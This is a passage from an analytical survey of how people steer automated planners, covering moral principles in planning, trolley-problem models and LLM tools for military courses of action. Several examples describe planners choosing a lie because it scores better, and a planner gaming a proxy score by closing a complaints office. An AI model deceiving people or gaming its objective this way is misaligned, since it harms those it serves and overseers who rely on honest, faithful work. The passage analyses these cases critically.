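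Each correction must remove at least one goal from every conflict. Suppose the shops were also open only during the match. Then {shopping, match} would be a second conflict, and the parent could give up either the match alone or both dinner and shopping. The planner answers "Why can't I cook dinner?" by looking for conflicts between dinner and the goals the current plan achieves. It answers "How can I cook dinner?" by looking for corrections that keep dinner.

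Fouilhé and colleagues tested two ways of presenting these answers, using a harder version of the parent's afternoon with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Participants had 15 minutes to find a set of compatible goals worth as many points as possible. One group chose questions from a menu and got answers from fixed templates. The other could type questions to an LLM, which translated them for the planner and put the planner's answers into ordinary English.

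| | Menu and templates | LLM conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum score | 9 | 10 |
| Average minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

Scores did not differ significantly, but participants rated the LLM version as significantly more helpful. People using it also asked half as many questions, partly because one question, such as whether any other goal would fit, could trigger many queries to the planner. In the LLM group, people who asked more questions scored higher. That may mean the conversation helped, or that more motivated people asked more and tried harder.

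The LLM correctly identified the type of question and the goals in 91 of 100 sampled questions. Most errors led to an unnecessary request for clarification or a reply that skipped the planner, and users typically had to ask again. This was easier than translating new goals, since all the goals were fixed in advance. Fouilhé and colleagues had also computed every conflict beforehand, because doing it during the conversation would have taken too long. A rover team that adds a new request in the middle of a meeting would therefore have to wait for its explanation.

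Both groups got explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much explanations help. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't include a group without explanations because an earlier study had already found that people did better with explanations of goal conflicts than with none. Together, the two studies suggest that information about conflicts improves results, while putting it into fluent English mainly makes it more pleasant to use.

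### Better plans or happier users

The same pattern may hold for whether people take part in planning at all. Cummings, How and colleagues (2011) found that people who guided the planners of unmanned vehicles improved the system's performance by up to 50 percent, though not on tasks that needed fast and exact calculation. So people can substantially improve the outcome by contributing what the planner lacks. The later experiments let everyone contribute and compared a simple interface with a richer one. None found that the richer interface significantly improved overall results.

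There is less evidence that interaction improves understanding. Clare and colleagues tested what operators knew about the mission, and those who could set several objectives did better. The AMBIPOM study and the study of goal conflicts measured how people felt about the tools, but did not test whether people could predict how a change would affect the plan. Feelings are a poor substitute for such a test, since Clare's most confident operators performed about as well as everyone else. Richer tools most consistently improved people's opinion of the tools or of their own work.

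Performance scores can also miss a benefit of control, because researchers decide what counts as a good result. Clare and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned missions for unmanned aircraft. An interface that did not let people change the objective produced the best plans, judged by mission time and the value of the targets. But participants gave the highest rating to the interface with the most control over the objective. They said afterwards that they had also considered risk, and each had their own idea of how much was acceptable. Their plans may therefore have been the ones they wanted, even though they scored worse on the researchers' criteria. A fairer test would ask people to choose between a plan they had steered and one they hadn't, without telling them which was which.

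## Building moral principles into planning

The six people in Forest's experiment cared about a risk that their scores left out. A plan's score often leaves out moral objections too. A planner that looks for the best-scoring way to reach a goal will include a lie or an injury if that improves the score, unless something in its input counts against that action.

Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral rules into computer systems, have two main ways to apply a moral principle to planning. A program can check a finished plan against the principle, or the planner can use the principle during its search to avoid unacceptable plans. Both methods require someone to first write down what is good and what is bad.

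### Why single actions are not enough

Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2020), in *Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, describe a self-driving car that has to get its passengers to a hospital by either a slow side road or a fast highway. The highway has a toll where the car must present an ID. If it presents its own, it pays a fine, and if it presents a false one, it avoids the fine by lying. Reaching the hospital is worth 10 points and taking the highway 5, while the fine counts as −6 and the lie as −2.

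Presenting either ID makes things worse when considered alone. A rule that rejected every such step would send the car down the side road even if the highway were worth 50 points. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) make the same argument in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* for having a program judge whole plans, because some steps lower the total for a while but are necessary for a much better result later.

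A program that checks one action at a time may also make the opposite mistake and miss harm caused by several actions together. Suppose a care robot gives a patient a painkiller at noon and another at one o'clock. Each dose is safe by itself, but the two together are an overdose.

### Five principles as tests of a plan

Lindner and colleagues add two things to an ordinary planning task. One is events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does, such as a tram rolling forward. The other is a function u that gives every action and every fact a moral value, which is negative for bad, zero for neutral and positive for good. The value of a state is the sum over the facts that are true in it:

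u(s) = Σ u(f), over every fact f that is true in s

The value of an action doesn't have to match the values of the facts it brings about. A modeller can call lying bad even if all its effects are good, because in some moral theories an act's value doesn't depend on its consequences.

With these values, each moral principle becomes a test that a plan passes or fails:

| Principle | A plan is permissible if |
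|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions has a negative value |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable state has a higher value than the plan's final state |
| Do no harm | Every bad fact in the final state would still be true if the agent skipped any of the plan's actions, in any combination |
| Do no instrumental harm | No bad fact in the final state is a means to a goal |
| Double effect | It meets the five conditions below |

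The do-no-harm test compares the plan with what would have happened if the robot had skipped some of its actions. If skipping one action makes a later one impossible, the program skips the later one too. It has to try skipping combinations of actions because several actions can each be enough to cause the same harm. For example, if a robot leaves two taps running and either would flood the flat, a test that skipped one action at a time would wrongly pass the plan, because the other tap would still cause the flood. The robot with the painkillers also fails the do-no-harm test, since skipping either dose avoids the overdose, though it passes deontology if giving a dose has a value of zero.

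A fact is a means to a goal if the plan would miss that goal without it. To test this, the program deletes the fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions and replays the plan. Here too, it has to try combinations of actions, because more than one action may produce the same fact. In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. The light is a means to that goal, but the object stays visible unless the program deletes the light from the effects of both actions.

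The principle of double effect permits some harms as side effects that it would forbid as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits it to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to justify killing in self-defence. In Lindner and colleagues' version, a plan has to meet five conditions:

1. It is permissible under deontology.
2. At least one of its goals is good.
3. None of its goals is bad.
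4. It does no instrumental harm.
5. Its final state has a value above zero.

One moral principle for planning is based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to cause harm or allow it through inaction. A plan violates this principle if its final state includes any harm that some other plan would have avoided.

### Pulling the lever and pushing the man

Lindner and colleagues apply these tests to two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In the first version, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts the tram onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a footbridge onto the track, which kills him.

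In both models, the five people's survival has a value of 5 and their death −5, while the one man's survival has a value of 1 and his death −1. Pulling the lever has a value of 0 and pushing the man −1. The goal in both is for the five to survive.

If the bystander pulls the lever at the start, the tram moves onto the side track at time 1 and kills the man at time 2. The final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If the bystander does nothing, it is worth 1 − 5 = −4. The footbridge gives exactly the same totals, 4 for pushing and −4 for doing nothing. The verdicts are:

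| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Asimov's law | Impermissible | Impermissible |

Utilitarianism treats the two cases alike because their final states have the same values. Deontology separates them only because the modeller gave pushing a value of −1. In the test for instrumental harm, the program instead derives the difference from how the events unfold. If it deletes the man's death from the effects of pushing him, he stays on the bridge and the tram kills the five, so his death was a means to saving them. If it deletes the death of the man on the side track, the five still survive, so his death was not a means to saving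 them.

The do-no-harm principle permits standing by, but standing by doesn't achieve the goal. A planner that had to follow the principle would therefore find no plan, and the five people would die.

The formal version of double effect is also more lenient than the traditional one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one standard formulation requires the agent to avoid the harm if the good effect is possible without it. Lindner and colleagues' five conditions don't include this requirement. Suppose the bystander could also pull a brake that stops the tram and saves all six people. Diverting the tram onto the one man would still satisfy all five conditions. Utilitarianism would rule out diverting the tram, because the brake leads to a better state, worth 6.

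### How hard the checks are

Lindner and colleagues also worked out how the difficulty of each check grows with the size of the problem:

| Principle | What the program may have to examine | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Each action in the plan, once | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm, do no instrumental harm, double effect | Combinations of the plan's actions or effects | co-NP-complete |
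| Utilitarianism, Asimov's law | States that other plans could reach | PSPACE-complete |

A deontological check of a plan with 5,000 actions takes 5,000 look-ups. For the co-NP-complete checks, a violation is easy to confirm once the right actions to skip are known, but finding them can require trying every combination. A plan with 50 actions has more than 10¹⁵ combinations, and no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. The PSPACE-complete checks are as hard as planning itself, because a program must show that no state better than the plan's final state can be reached.

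These results describe the worst case, and many plans are much easier to check. If the final state contains no bad facts, the plan passes do-no-harm without further checking. But an exact check could easily be infeasible for plans like Myers's air campaign plans, which have several thousand nodes and involve plenty of harm.

The check that needs the least computation only looks up values that somebody has already assigned, so it leaves most of the moral judgment to the modeller. Utilitarianism requires the most computation and can be absurdly demanding. If a delivery robot's model also lets it pick up litter, and a clean street is worth one point, any delivery that leaves the litter there is impermissible.

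### Steering the search

A check shows the user that a plan is impermissible but doesn't supply a better one. If most of the plans that score well on the planner's objective are impermissible, a planner that generates plans and then has each one checked may have to produce many before one passes.

In a student project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, added a moral penalty to the score that decides which partial plan the planner extends next:

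f(n) = g(n) + ω × g_moral(n) + h(n)

Here g is the cost so far, h is the estimated cost of reaching the goal, and g_moral counts the bad facts that the agent could have avoided by skipping some of its earlier actions. The weight ω sets how strongly the search avoids them. Suppose one partial plan has cost 2 and caused one avoidable bad fact, another has cost 4 and caused none, and h is 3 for both. Without the penalty they score 5 and 7, so the planner extends the first plan. Setting ω to 5 raises the first plan's score to 10, so the planner extends the second instead.

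The planner can't discard a partial plan just because it causes harm, since a later action may undo the harm. A robot that takes away a patient's walking frame to clean the floor may bring it back afterwards. The do-no-harm principle applies only to the final state, so it permits this. A user who objects to temporary harm has to add to the model a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

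Computing the penalty exactly requires tracking every combination of skipped actions, and each new action can double the number of combinations. Benninger's quicker approximation counts all the bad facts in the current state, whoever caused them. The program then applies the full do-no-harm test to any plan that reaches the goal. It may not return the optimal permissible plan, because the penalty can push that plan too far down the queue.

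In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) instead rewrite the domain model so that every plan for the new model is permissible. For deontology, their program deletes all bad actions. For do-no-harm, it adds a variable for each bad fact to record whether the agent's actions have produced it, and requires that no bad fact the agent produced is true at the end of the plan. For utilitarianism, it lists sets of facts from best to worst and uses the planner to check whether each one can be reached. The utilitarian method is practical only for small models.

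Krarup and colleagues made do-no-harm this simple by changing the definition of causing harm. In their version, an agent causes a bad fact if one of its actions has that fact as an effect and the fact is true at the end of the plan. A robot that washes a corridor floor that is already dangerously wet has therefore caused the danger, whereas under Lindner and colleagues' definition it has not, because the floor would have been wet anyway.

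The simpler version also leaves out timed events. Krarup and colleagues' model lists the one man's coming death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, so the modeller has to work out where the tram will go, whereas in Lindner and colleagues' model the program works it out.

### Moral costs

These rewritten models treat a moral principle as a hard constraint. Another approach is to penalise wrongs and let the planner weigh them against everything else. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny, 2021) introduced "ethical rules" for this purpose. The rules attach moral features to events in a plan, and the user states preferences among the features. A program can then translate the rules into PDDL preferences, or in a later version into action costs, which ordinary planners can minimise.

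Planners that minimise costs generally can't use negative costs, so a benefit has to be expressed as a cost for going without it. For the trip to the hospital, the last column of this table gives a cost of 5 for missing the highway, 6 for the fine and 2 for the lie.

| Plan | Total value | As a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Side road | 10 | 5 |
| Highway with own ID | 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 | 6 |
| Highway with false ID | 10 + 5 − 2 = 13 | 2 |

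The car lies because lying is the least bad way to save time and avoid the fine. Jedwabny and colleagues' framework also allows strict norms, such as one in their example that prohibits lying. Under that norm, the best remaining plan is to take the side road.

The user could get the same result by raising the penalty for lying above 5. But like setting penalty weights in PDDL 3, this works only while the other numbers stay the same. Suppose a passenger is seriously ill and the highway is now worth 12. The side road still scores 10, and the highway scores 16 with the car's own ID. If the penalty for lying is 5.5, the highway with a false ID scores 16.5, so the car lies again. If lying is prohibited, the car takes the highway under its own ID and pays the fine.

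Users who would want the car to lie in an emergency should use a cost, while those who think a car should never give a false identity need the prohibition.

### Ranked values

Ranking values avoids the need to assign them numbers. In Grandi, Lorini and colleagues' *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), the user writes each value as a formula in linear temporal logic and ranks the values by priority. As in Bienvenu and colleagues' system, a lower priority level only breaks ties between plans that do equally well on the levels above it.

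Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. These are the results away from the theatre:

| Condition | Ask, then move | Sound the horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Value 1: never do anything dangerous | Met | Met |
| Value 2: never annoy anyone | Met | Broken |
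| Goal: reach the destination | Met | Met |
| Goal: reach it without delay | Broken | Met |

The robot's choice of plan depends on where its goals rank relative to its two values, which Grandi and colleagues call its "degree of morality". At degree 3 the goals rank below both values, so the robot asks politely. At degree 2 they rank between the two values, which might suit an urgent delivery, and the robot sounds its horn. Near the theatre it still asks politely, because the horn would break the first value. At degree 1 the goals would rank first and the robot would sound its horn even near the theatre, so Grandi and colleagues recommend allowing only degrees 2 and 3.

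This lets hospital staff steer the robot simply by telling it that a delivery is urgent, without setting any weights. Whoever ranked the values has already decided what the robot must not do, even for an urgent delivery.

However, each value is either met or broken, and Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that this works badly for some values. Once the robot has annoyed one person, it has broken the second value, which then gives it no reason to avoid annoying anyone else. The preference for plane 1 in Kim and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation.

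When several values share a level, there are two ways to compare plans. One is to count how many values each plan meets. The other is to rank a plan higher only if it meets every value the other plan meets and at least one more. This method can't rank a plan that protects only privacy against one that protects only dignity. Comparing two plans this way is quick, but finding out whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as is finding out whether any plan can meet all the values at once. For a large problem, the robot may therefore have to settle for the best plan it has found so far.

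### Uncertainty about outcomes and theories

The methods so far assume that actions have predictable results and that the user has chosen a moral theory. When results are uncertain, a planner usually returns a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation that may arise. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, treat a moral principle as a test that each policy passes or fails. The planner looks for the policy that does the task best among those that pass:

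maximise V(π), subject to ρ(π)

Here V is the expected value of the policy π for the task, and ρ is the moral principle. No gain in speed or money can justify violating the principle. But every car journey has a small chance of injuring someone, so a do-no-harm rule that covered every possible outcome would forbid all driving. Someone therefore has to decide how small a risk is acceptable.

Users may also be unsure or disagree about which moral theory is right. A standard example in machine ethics is whether to steal insulin for someone who urgently needs it. One person may care mainly about the life at stake and another about the theft, and neither may know whether the owner has insulin to spare. A planner can evaluate each policy under several theories, and users can rank the theories, giving equal rank to any they can't choose between.

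On the trip to the hospital, the planner might use one theory that adds up the points and another that forbids lying. If the ban on lying ranks first, the car takes the side road, the better of the two honest plans. If the points rank first, it lies. If the two theories rank equally, their conflict over the lie remains, and the planner needs another rule to resolve it.

One option is to weight each theory by how likely the user thinks it is to be right. But this turns a prohibition back into a penalty, and the user again has to choose how many points to deduct. If both theories are equally likely, and a lie counts as −x under the second, lying scores (13 − x)/2 and the side road scores 10/2, so the car lies whenever x is below 3.

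### Letting a language model draft the rules

Writing moral rules for each new situation takes a lot of work, partly because what a principle requires can depend on the situation. Concern for a passenger's welfare may justify an unauthorised shortcut if the passenger needs a doctor, but not on a leisure trip. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which an LLM drafts the rules and a person corrects them.

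The user uploads a planning problem and its domain model, describes the situation, and enters general principles such as privacy or beneficence (the duty to do good). The LLM proposes specific rules in English and gives a reason for each. Each rule has moral features, such as dishonesty, which are marked as positive or negative. The user rates each feature's importance from 1 to 5 and can add, delete or rewrite rules.

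The LLM then translates the rules into an extension of PDDL for moral rules. The user reviews this code next to the English version, and a program converts it into action costs for a conventional planner. The last page shows the resulting plan beside the one the planner produces without the rules.

That comparison is useful because it shows whether the rules changed the plan. If the two plans are identical, the user can investigate whether the original was already acceptable or the rules had no effect. Few other methods for steering planners offer such a direct test. The comparison doesn't show whether a changed plan follows the principles the user had in mind.

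The ratings are easy to enter, but their effect depends on how they translate into penalties. If a rating of 5 carried five times the penalty of a rating of 1, the planner could accept a serious wrong to avoid six minor ones. If the penalty for each rating exceeded any total of penalties for lower ratings, the planner would tolerate any number of minor wrongs to avoid one serious one. A user who enters a 5 for dishonesty could intend either, or could mean that the robot must never lie. No penalty can guarantee that the robot never lies, because every plan without a lie might carry a higher total penalty.

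Zhong and colleagues cite as evidence their earlier tests of the rule-writing method with an open LLM, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The rules scored 0.82 for similarity, and code generation succeeded in 82.2 percent of cases. According to the group's page *Machine Ethics*, the tests covered nine scenarios in three domains, and the code needed "minimal manual edits". Zhong and colleagues call the results promising but not exceptional.

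The similarity score comes from Sentence-BERT, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares the lists. Such scores mostly reflect whether two sentences are about the same topic. "The robot may enter the bedroom without asking" and "The robot may not enter the bedroom without asking" are likely to score as very similar, though one permits what the other forbids. An average of 0.82 therefore suggests that the LLM wrote rules on the right topics, but it is weak evidence that the rules are correct.

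The success rate for code is similarly limited because code that runs can still be wrong, as Rosa and colleagues' tests showed. Neither figure measures whether the final plans were more ethical by anyone's standards, or whether users noticed bad rules and corrected them. Zhong and colleagues built the prototype for experts in fields such as elderly care, who are unlikely to know the PDDL needed to review the code. They leave that problem to future work.

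### The modeller's choices

All these methods depend on the values and facts that somebody wrote into the model, so an obvious objection is that the program only returns the modeller's opinion in a more impressive form. Small changes to the trolley models show how serious this objection is.

In the footbridge model, a single fact records that the man is dead on the track. A modeller could just as reasonably use two facts, one for where he is and one for whether he is alive. In that version, if the program deletes his death from the effects of the push, his heavy body is still on the track, so the tram still stops and the five survive. His death is no longer a means to saving them, so pushing him passes the test for instrumental harm. If the modeller also gives the push a value of 0, on the grounds that pushing people isn't always wrong, it passes the test for double effect as well.

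Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. It's hard to say in general when a harm is so close to the means that the agent must intend it too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution. The problem is easier to miss in the formal version, because splitting one fact into two looks like a technical decision.

Irrelevant facts can also change the verdict. Suppose pulling the lever would save one person and kill five. The final state is then worth 1 − 5 = −4, and double effect forbids pulling the lever. If the final state also includes ten people who are safe at home, far from the tram, and each is worth one point, the total becomes 6 and pulling the lever becomes permissible. This happens because the fifth condition adds up the value of every fact in the final state. The condition would be safer if it counted only what the plan changed.

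The choice of goal also affects whether a permissible plan exists. Krarup and colleagues' trolley model includes an action for refraining, and its goal is only that the decision has been made. Under do-no-harm, their planner returns a plan to refrain, whereas Lindner and colleagues' model has no permissible plan that achieves its goal.

Modellers may not be neutral when they make these choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A modeller who already thinks that pushing the man is wrong may be more inclined to describe his death as part of the means, and the program will then classify the push as wrong. The encyclopedia also gives a reason to doubt that trolley cases are good precedents for self-driving cars. A bystander at a lever has no special duty to anyone on the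 tracks, but a car may have different duties to its passengers, to other drivers and to pedestrians.

One reply is that the values are at least explicit. Anyone who reads the footbridge model can see that pushing has a value of −1 and argue about it. This is impossible when an LLM writes the plan, because its moral assumptions are spread across billions of numbers. Being explicit is an advantage for values and rankings, but it helps less with a choice like the one between one fact and two, because a reader has to know what to look for.

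Another reply is that users can inspect the reasons for a verdict. In Grandi and colleagues' rankings, a single value or set of values always decides between two plans, so the robot's choice not to use its horn can be explained in one line. Krarup and colleagues' program finds the reasons a plan is impermissible. If a plan contains two bad actions, either of which is enough to rule it out, the program can report both, so the user knows that removing only one won't make the plan permissible.

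Users can also ask the planner to compare its choice with an alternative. In Krarup and colleagues' example, a railway controller asks why the planner did not pull the lever. The program looks for a plan that pulls the lever without causing harm. There is none, so it drops the moral requirement, plans again and explains that the new plan would cause one person's death. The controller then repeats the question under utilitarianism, learns that pulling the lever is permissible because it saves more lives, and decides to pull it.

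This lets people explore what each principle would allow, and also lets them switch principles until one permits the plan they wanted. Krarup and colleagues present this as a way for users to find a plan that meets their own moral standards, and it may serve that purpose for someone still working out those standards. But if the principle is meant to restrict the user, someone else has to choose it.

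Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a robot's judgements. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read the robot's verdict on the lever, with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm, and then predicted its verdict on the footbridge. People who read the utilitarian explanation thought it significantly more likely that the robot would approve of pushing the man. The verdict alone can't explain this, because the deontological group had also read that pulling the lever was permissible. Explanations that also discussed the alternative action had no significant advantage.

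The deontological explanation was that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. It didn't mention pushing people, so participants had to judge that for themselves, and they tended to agree with the modellers that it is bad. Agreement is easy when most people condemn the act. In an unfamiliar domain, users may not guess which actions the modeller has marked as bad.

An explanation can also include only what is in the model. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a care robot whose goal is to get an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. It can beg him, or lie that it will be decommissioned if he doesn't stay healthy. The program's explanation is that the second plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad. Lying counts as bad because the modeller gave it a negative value. If the modeller had overlooked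 that begging might distress Frank, the explanation would omit that.

A more demanding check would change the model instead of the plan. Several people could model the same situation separately, or a program could create different versions by splitting and merging facts. The user could then run the same tests on each version. A plan to push the man would pass in some versions and fail in others, which would show the user that the verdict depends on how someone described his death.

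## Putting commander's intent into military planning

Modellers choose a planner's facts and values before it runs, and in a battle both can be out of date within minutes. Armies faced this problem long before they had planning software. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. He gave his commanders an objective and general instructions, and let them decide the tactical details.

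### What a commander's intent contains

The US Army calls its version of this approach mission command. Its manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) defines the commander's intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired military end state. The intent should let subordinates achieve the commander's aims without further orders, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". The US Space Force's *Space Doctrine Publication 6-0, Mission Command* (2024) also makes intent part of mission command.

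Commanders write the intent themselves and keep it to a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. The intent may include the purpose of the operation, the key tasks and the end state. Key tasks are things the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of ground, and the commander gives a purpose for each. The end state describes the condition the commander wants the force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilians to be in when the operation ends.

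The intent also limits how far subordinates may depart from their orders. They follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, and then contact the commander if there is time. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, the manual requires them to depart from their orders, provided they stay within the intent. They also have to consider whether acting alone would disrupt coordination with other units.

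In July 1943, for example, winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Their plan was now useless, but they knew its purpose was to form a buffer ahead of a landing by sea, so small groups attacked whatever enemy positions and communication lines they found nearby. Enemy reports overestimated their strength by up to a factor of ten.

### Sorting one statement of intent

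Here is a fictional statement of intent:

> Relief convoys must reach Arden, which is running out of food. Take the Tarn bridge and open it to traffic by 1800 on Friday. Do not fire into the hospital district. Keep our losses low and the bridge intact. When we leave, the townspeople should trust their new council.

To give this to a planner, someone has to decide how to treat each part:

| Part | Treatment | What the modeller has to supply |
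|---|---|---|
| Convoys reach Arden | Goal | The roads, the vehicles and the threats to them |
| Take and open the bridge by 1800 on Friday | Goal or preference | A decision about whether the bridge matters for its own sake |
| No fire into the hospital district | Hard constraint | A boundary, and the area that each weapon can hit |
| Low losses, bridge intact | Preferences | A penalty for each casualty and for damage to the bridge |
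| The townspeople trust the council | None that keeps its meaning | A substitute, such as the number of complaints |

The choice about the bridge matters most when something goes wrong. If taking it is a goal and the enemy blows it up, the planner can't find a plan. If the goal is for the convoys to arrive and taking the bridge is only a preference, the planner can send the trucks across a ford upstream. This is why commanders give a purpose for each key task.

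The last part is the hardest to formalise. If it were scored by counting complaints to the council, the planner could improve its score by closing the office that receives them.

A good subordinate also infers things that the commander left out. *ADP 6-0* quotes a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses Grant ordered William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army but left him free to plan the campaign. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. The quoted orders don't mention this, but Sherman inferred it from Grant's wish for all the armies to act together. To do the same, a planner would have to derive a new constraint from the commander's purpose.

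### Options, advice and enemy plans

Earlier automated military planners accepted guidance as constraints or advice, and none had to interpret a paragraph of intent. *Using AI Planning Technology for Army Small Unit Operations* (Tate, Levine and colleagues) describes a version of O-Plan, an HTN planner from the University of Edinburgh, for companies of around four platoons fighting in towns. In the test scenario, a company has to free civilians held by hostile forces in the central buildings of a small town. The planner's methods came from the Army's standard operating procedures.

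The commander starts by choosing objectives, resources, time limits and approaches from menus, and can add constraints. A second user works with O-Plan to produce several plans for each of the commander's options, and decides how much O-Plan may do on its own. The commander then compares the courses of action in an evaluation table. The options differ because the commander asked for different things, whereas a diverse planner uses a measure of distance between plans to make them differ.

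O-Plan also records what each action is for. For example, a platoon secures one building so that it can move on to the building where the civilians are. In the demonstration, soldiers find a minefield and wire blocking Platoon 4. O-Plan highlights the actions this affects and offers ways to clear the obstacles, leaving out those that need explosive charges, which no unit carries. It would ignore a landslide on a road that the plan doesn't use.

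Like a commander's intent, these records help the user repair a plan without losing its purpose. But they cover only the plan's own goals. O-Plan doesn't record why the commander wants the civilians freed, so it can't detect when that reason no longer applies.

Army users set the requirements for the system and confirmed that its approach and knowledge were realistic. Tate and colleagues do not report testing whether the system helped commanders plan better. They found the domain quite simple to search.

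In the same programme, SRI International worked on using SIPE-2 to plan for mechanised forces of battalion size or smaller in open country. SIPE-2 could take advice as well as constraints, as it did in the prepared air campaign demonstrations described earlier. The air campaign system also used more sophisticated evaluators than the simple ones in O-Plan's table.

Weasel, which Caroline Hayes and colleagues developed at the University of Minnesota in the early 2000s, generates courses of action the enemy might take. Users guide it by changing its constraints, so their guidance is about what the enemy might do rather than what they want. This complements a statement of intent, because a staff that has considered more enemy plans is less likely to face one it hasn't prepared for.

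### Drafting courses of action with an LLM

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) lets commanders describe a mission in ordinary language. The commander supplies the objective, the terrain, the position of every known unit and, in one version, a map image. The prompt also contains excerpts from military doctrine. Within seconds, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4 with vision drafts courses of action, each with a name, a short description of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. The commander picks one and asks for changes in writing.

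Goecks and Waytowich tested the program in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. For each version of the program they generated five plans and simulated each ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so those 50 runs are closer to five independent results than to 50.

Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than the earlier AI systems. Feedback raised the scores further and made them more consistent. The best version's average score was 3.4 percent below that of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. But COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because each unit got a single command for the whole battle, while the expert and the earlier systems could give new orders throughout.

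Every plan received the same feedback. The first instruction was for both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy aviation unit. The second was to send only the scout to one bridge and split most of the other units into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. Mission command leaves such detailed orders to subordinates. The feedback gave no reasons, so it would not have indicated what the friendly aircraft should do if the enemy aircraft had left the area. The results show that an LLM can turn good tactical orders into a better plan, but they are weak evidence for Goecks and Waytowich's conclusion that the plans matched the commander's intent, which was not measured separately.

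The score was a poor substitute for such a measure. It gave 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Losing ten units to destroy ten therefore left the score unchanged, and seizing the objective earned no separate points. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses COA-GPT as a case study to warn against relying on numbers in war. Its main historical example is the US body count in Vietnam. Units inflated the count to please their superiors, and only 2 percent of American commanders in a later study considered it a valid measure of success.

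Later systems add more checking and revision. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several LLM agents that explore routes, assess the situation, coordinate the units and check hard constraints. In simulation, it improved mission success by 19.4 percent and cut operational costs by 41.7 percent compared with an LLM that planned in one step. The simulated enemy predicts where important units will go and reacts to them, which is a harder test than COA-GPT's fixed defenders. But the friendly side follows its plan strictly, without adapting to the enemy.

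*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning method for a mechanised battalion that does let the plan change. The method generates thousands of alternative actions, uses field manuals to estimate their results, and proposes revised courses of action as the battle develops. It can respond to losses and delays as long as the manuals' estimates still apply.

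None of these tests shows how well an LLM understands what a higher commander wants. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, come closer by testing mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before proposing solutions. Twenty LLMs each read packets of ten to twelve documents and wrote briefs, which another LLM graded against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best LLM got 62 percent right. These are the average pass rates across LLMs for some kinds of requirement:

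| What the brief had to contain | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% |
| The higher mission and intent | 66% |
| Upcoming decision points and places to watch | 38% |
| The information the commander needs for decisions | 31% |
| Anything stated in one document | 58% |
| Anything the LLM had to infer | 33% |

In one scenario, US forces must protect Cuban civilians while also preparing plans for regime change, which they may carry out only if later ordered to. A good brief keeps the two tasks apart because the second could undermine the first. Seeing that conflict takes the kind of inference Sherman made, and LLMs missed two thirds of such points. They were much better at repeating an intent than at anticipating the decisions it would have to guide. The benchmark includes no briefs written by human staffs, so it doesn't show whether officers would do better under the same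 conditions. The expert graders also agreed only moderately with one another.

### What armed forces use in 2026

US forces already use LLMs for planning. Planners at U.S. Forces Japan used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, a military data platform, and tried Ask Sage, which offers models from several companies. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Maven and Claude helped generate and prioritise targets, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*.

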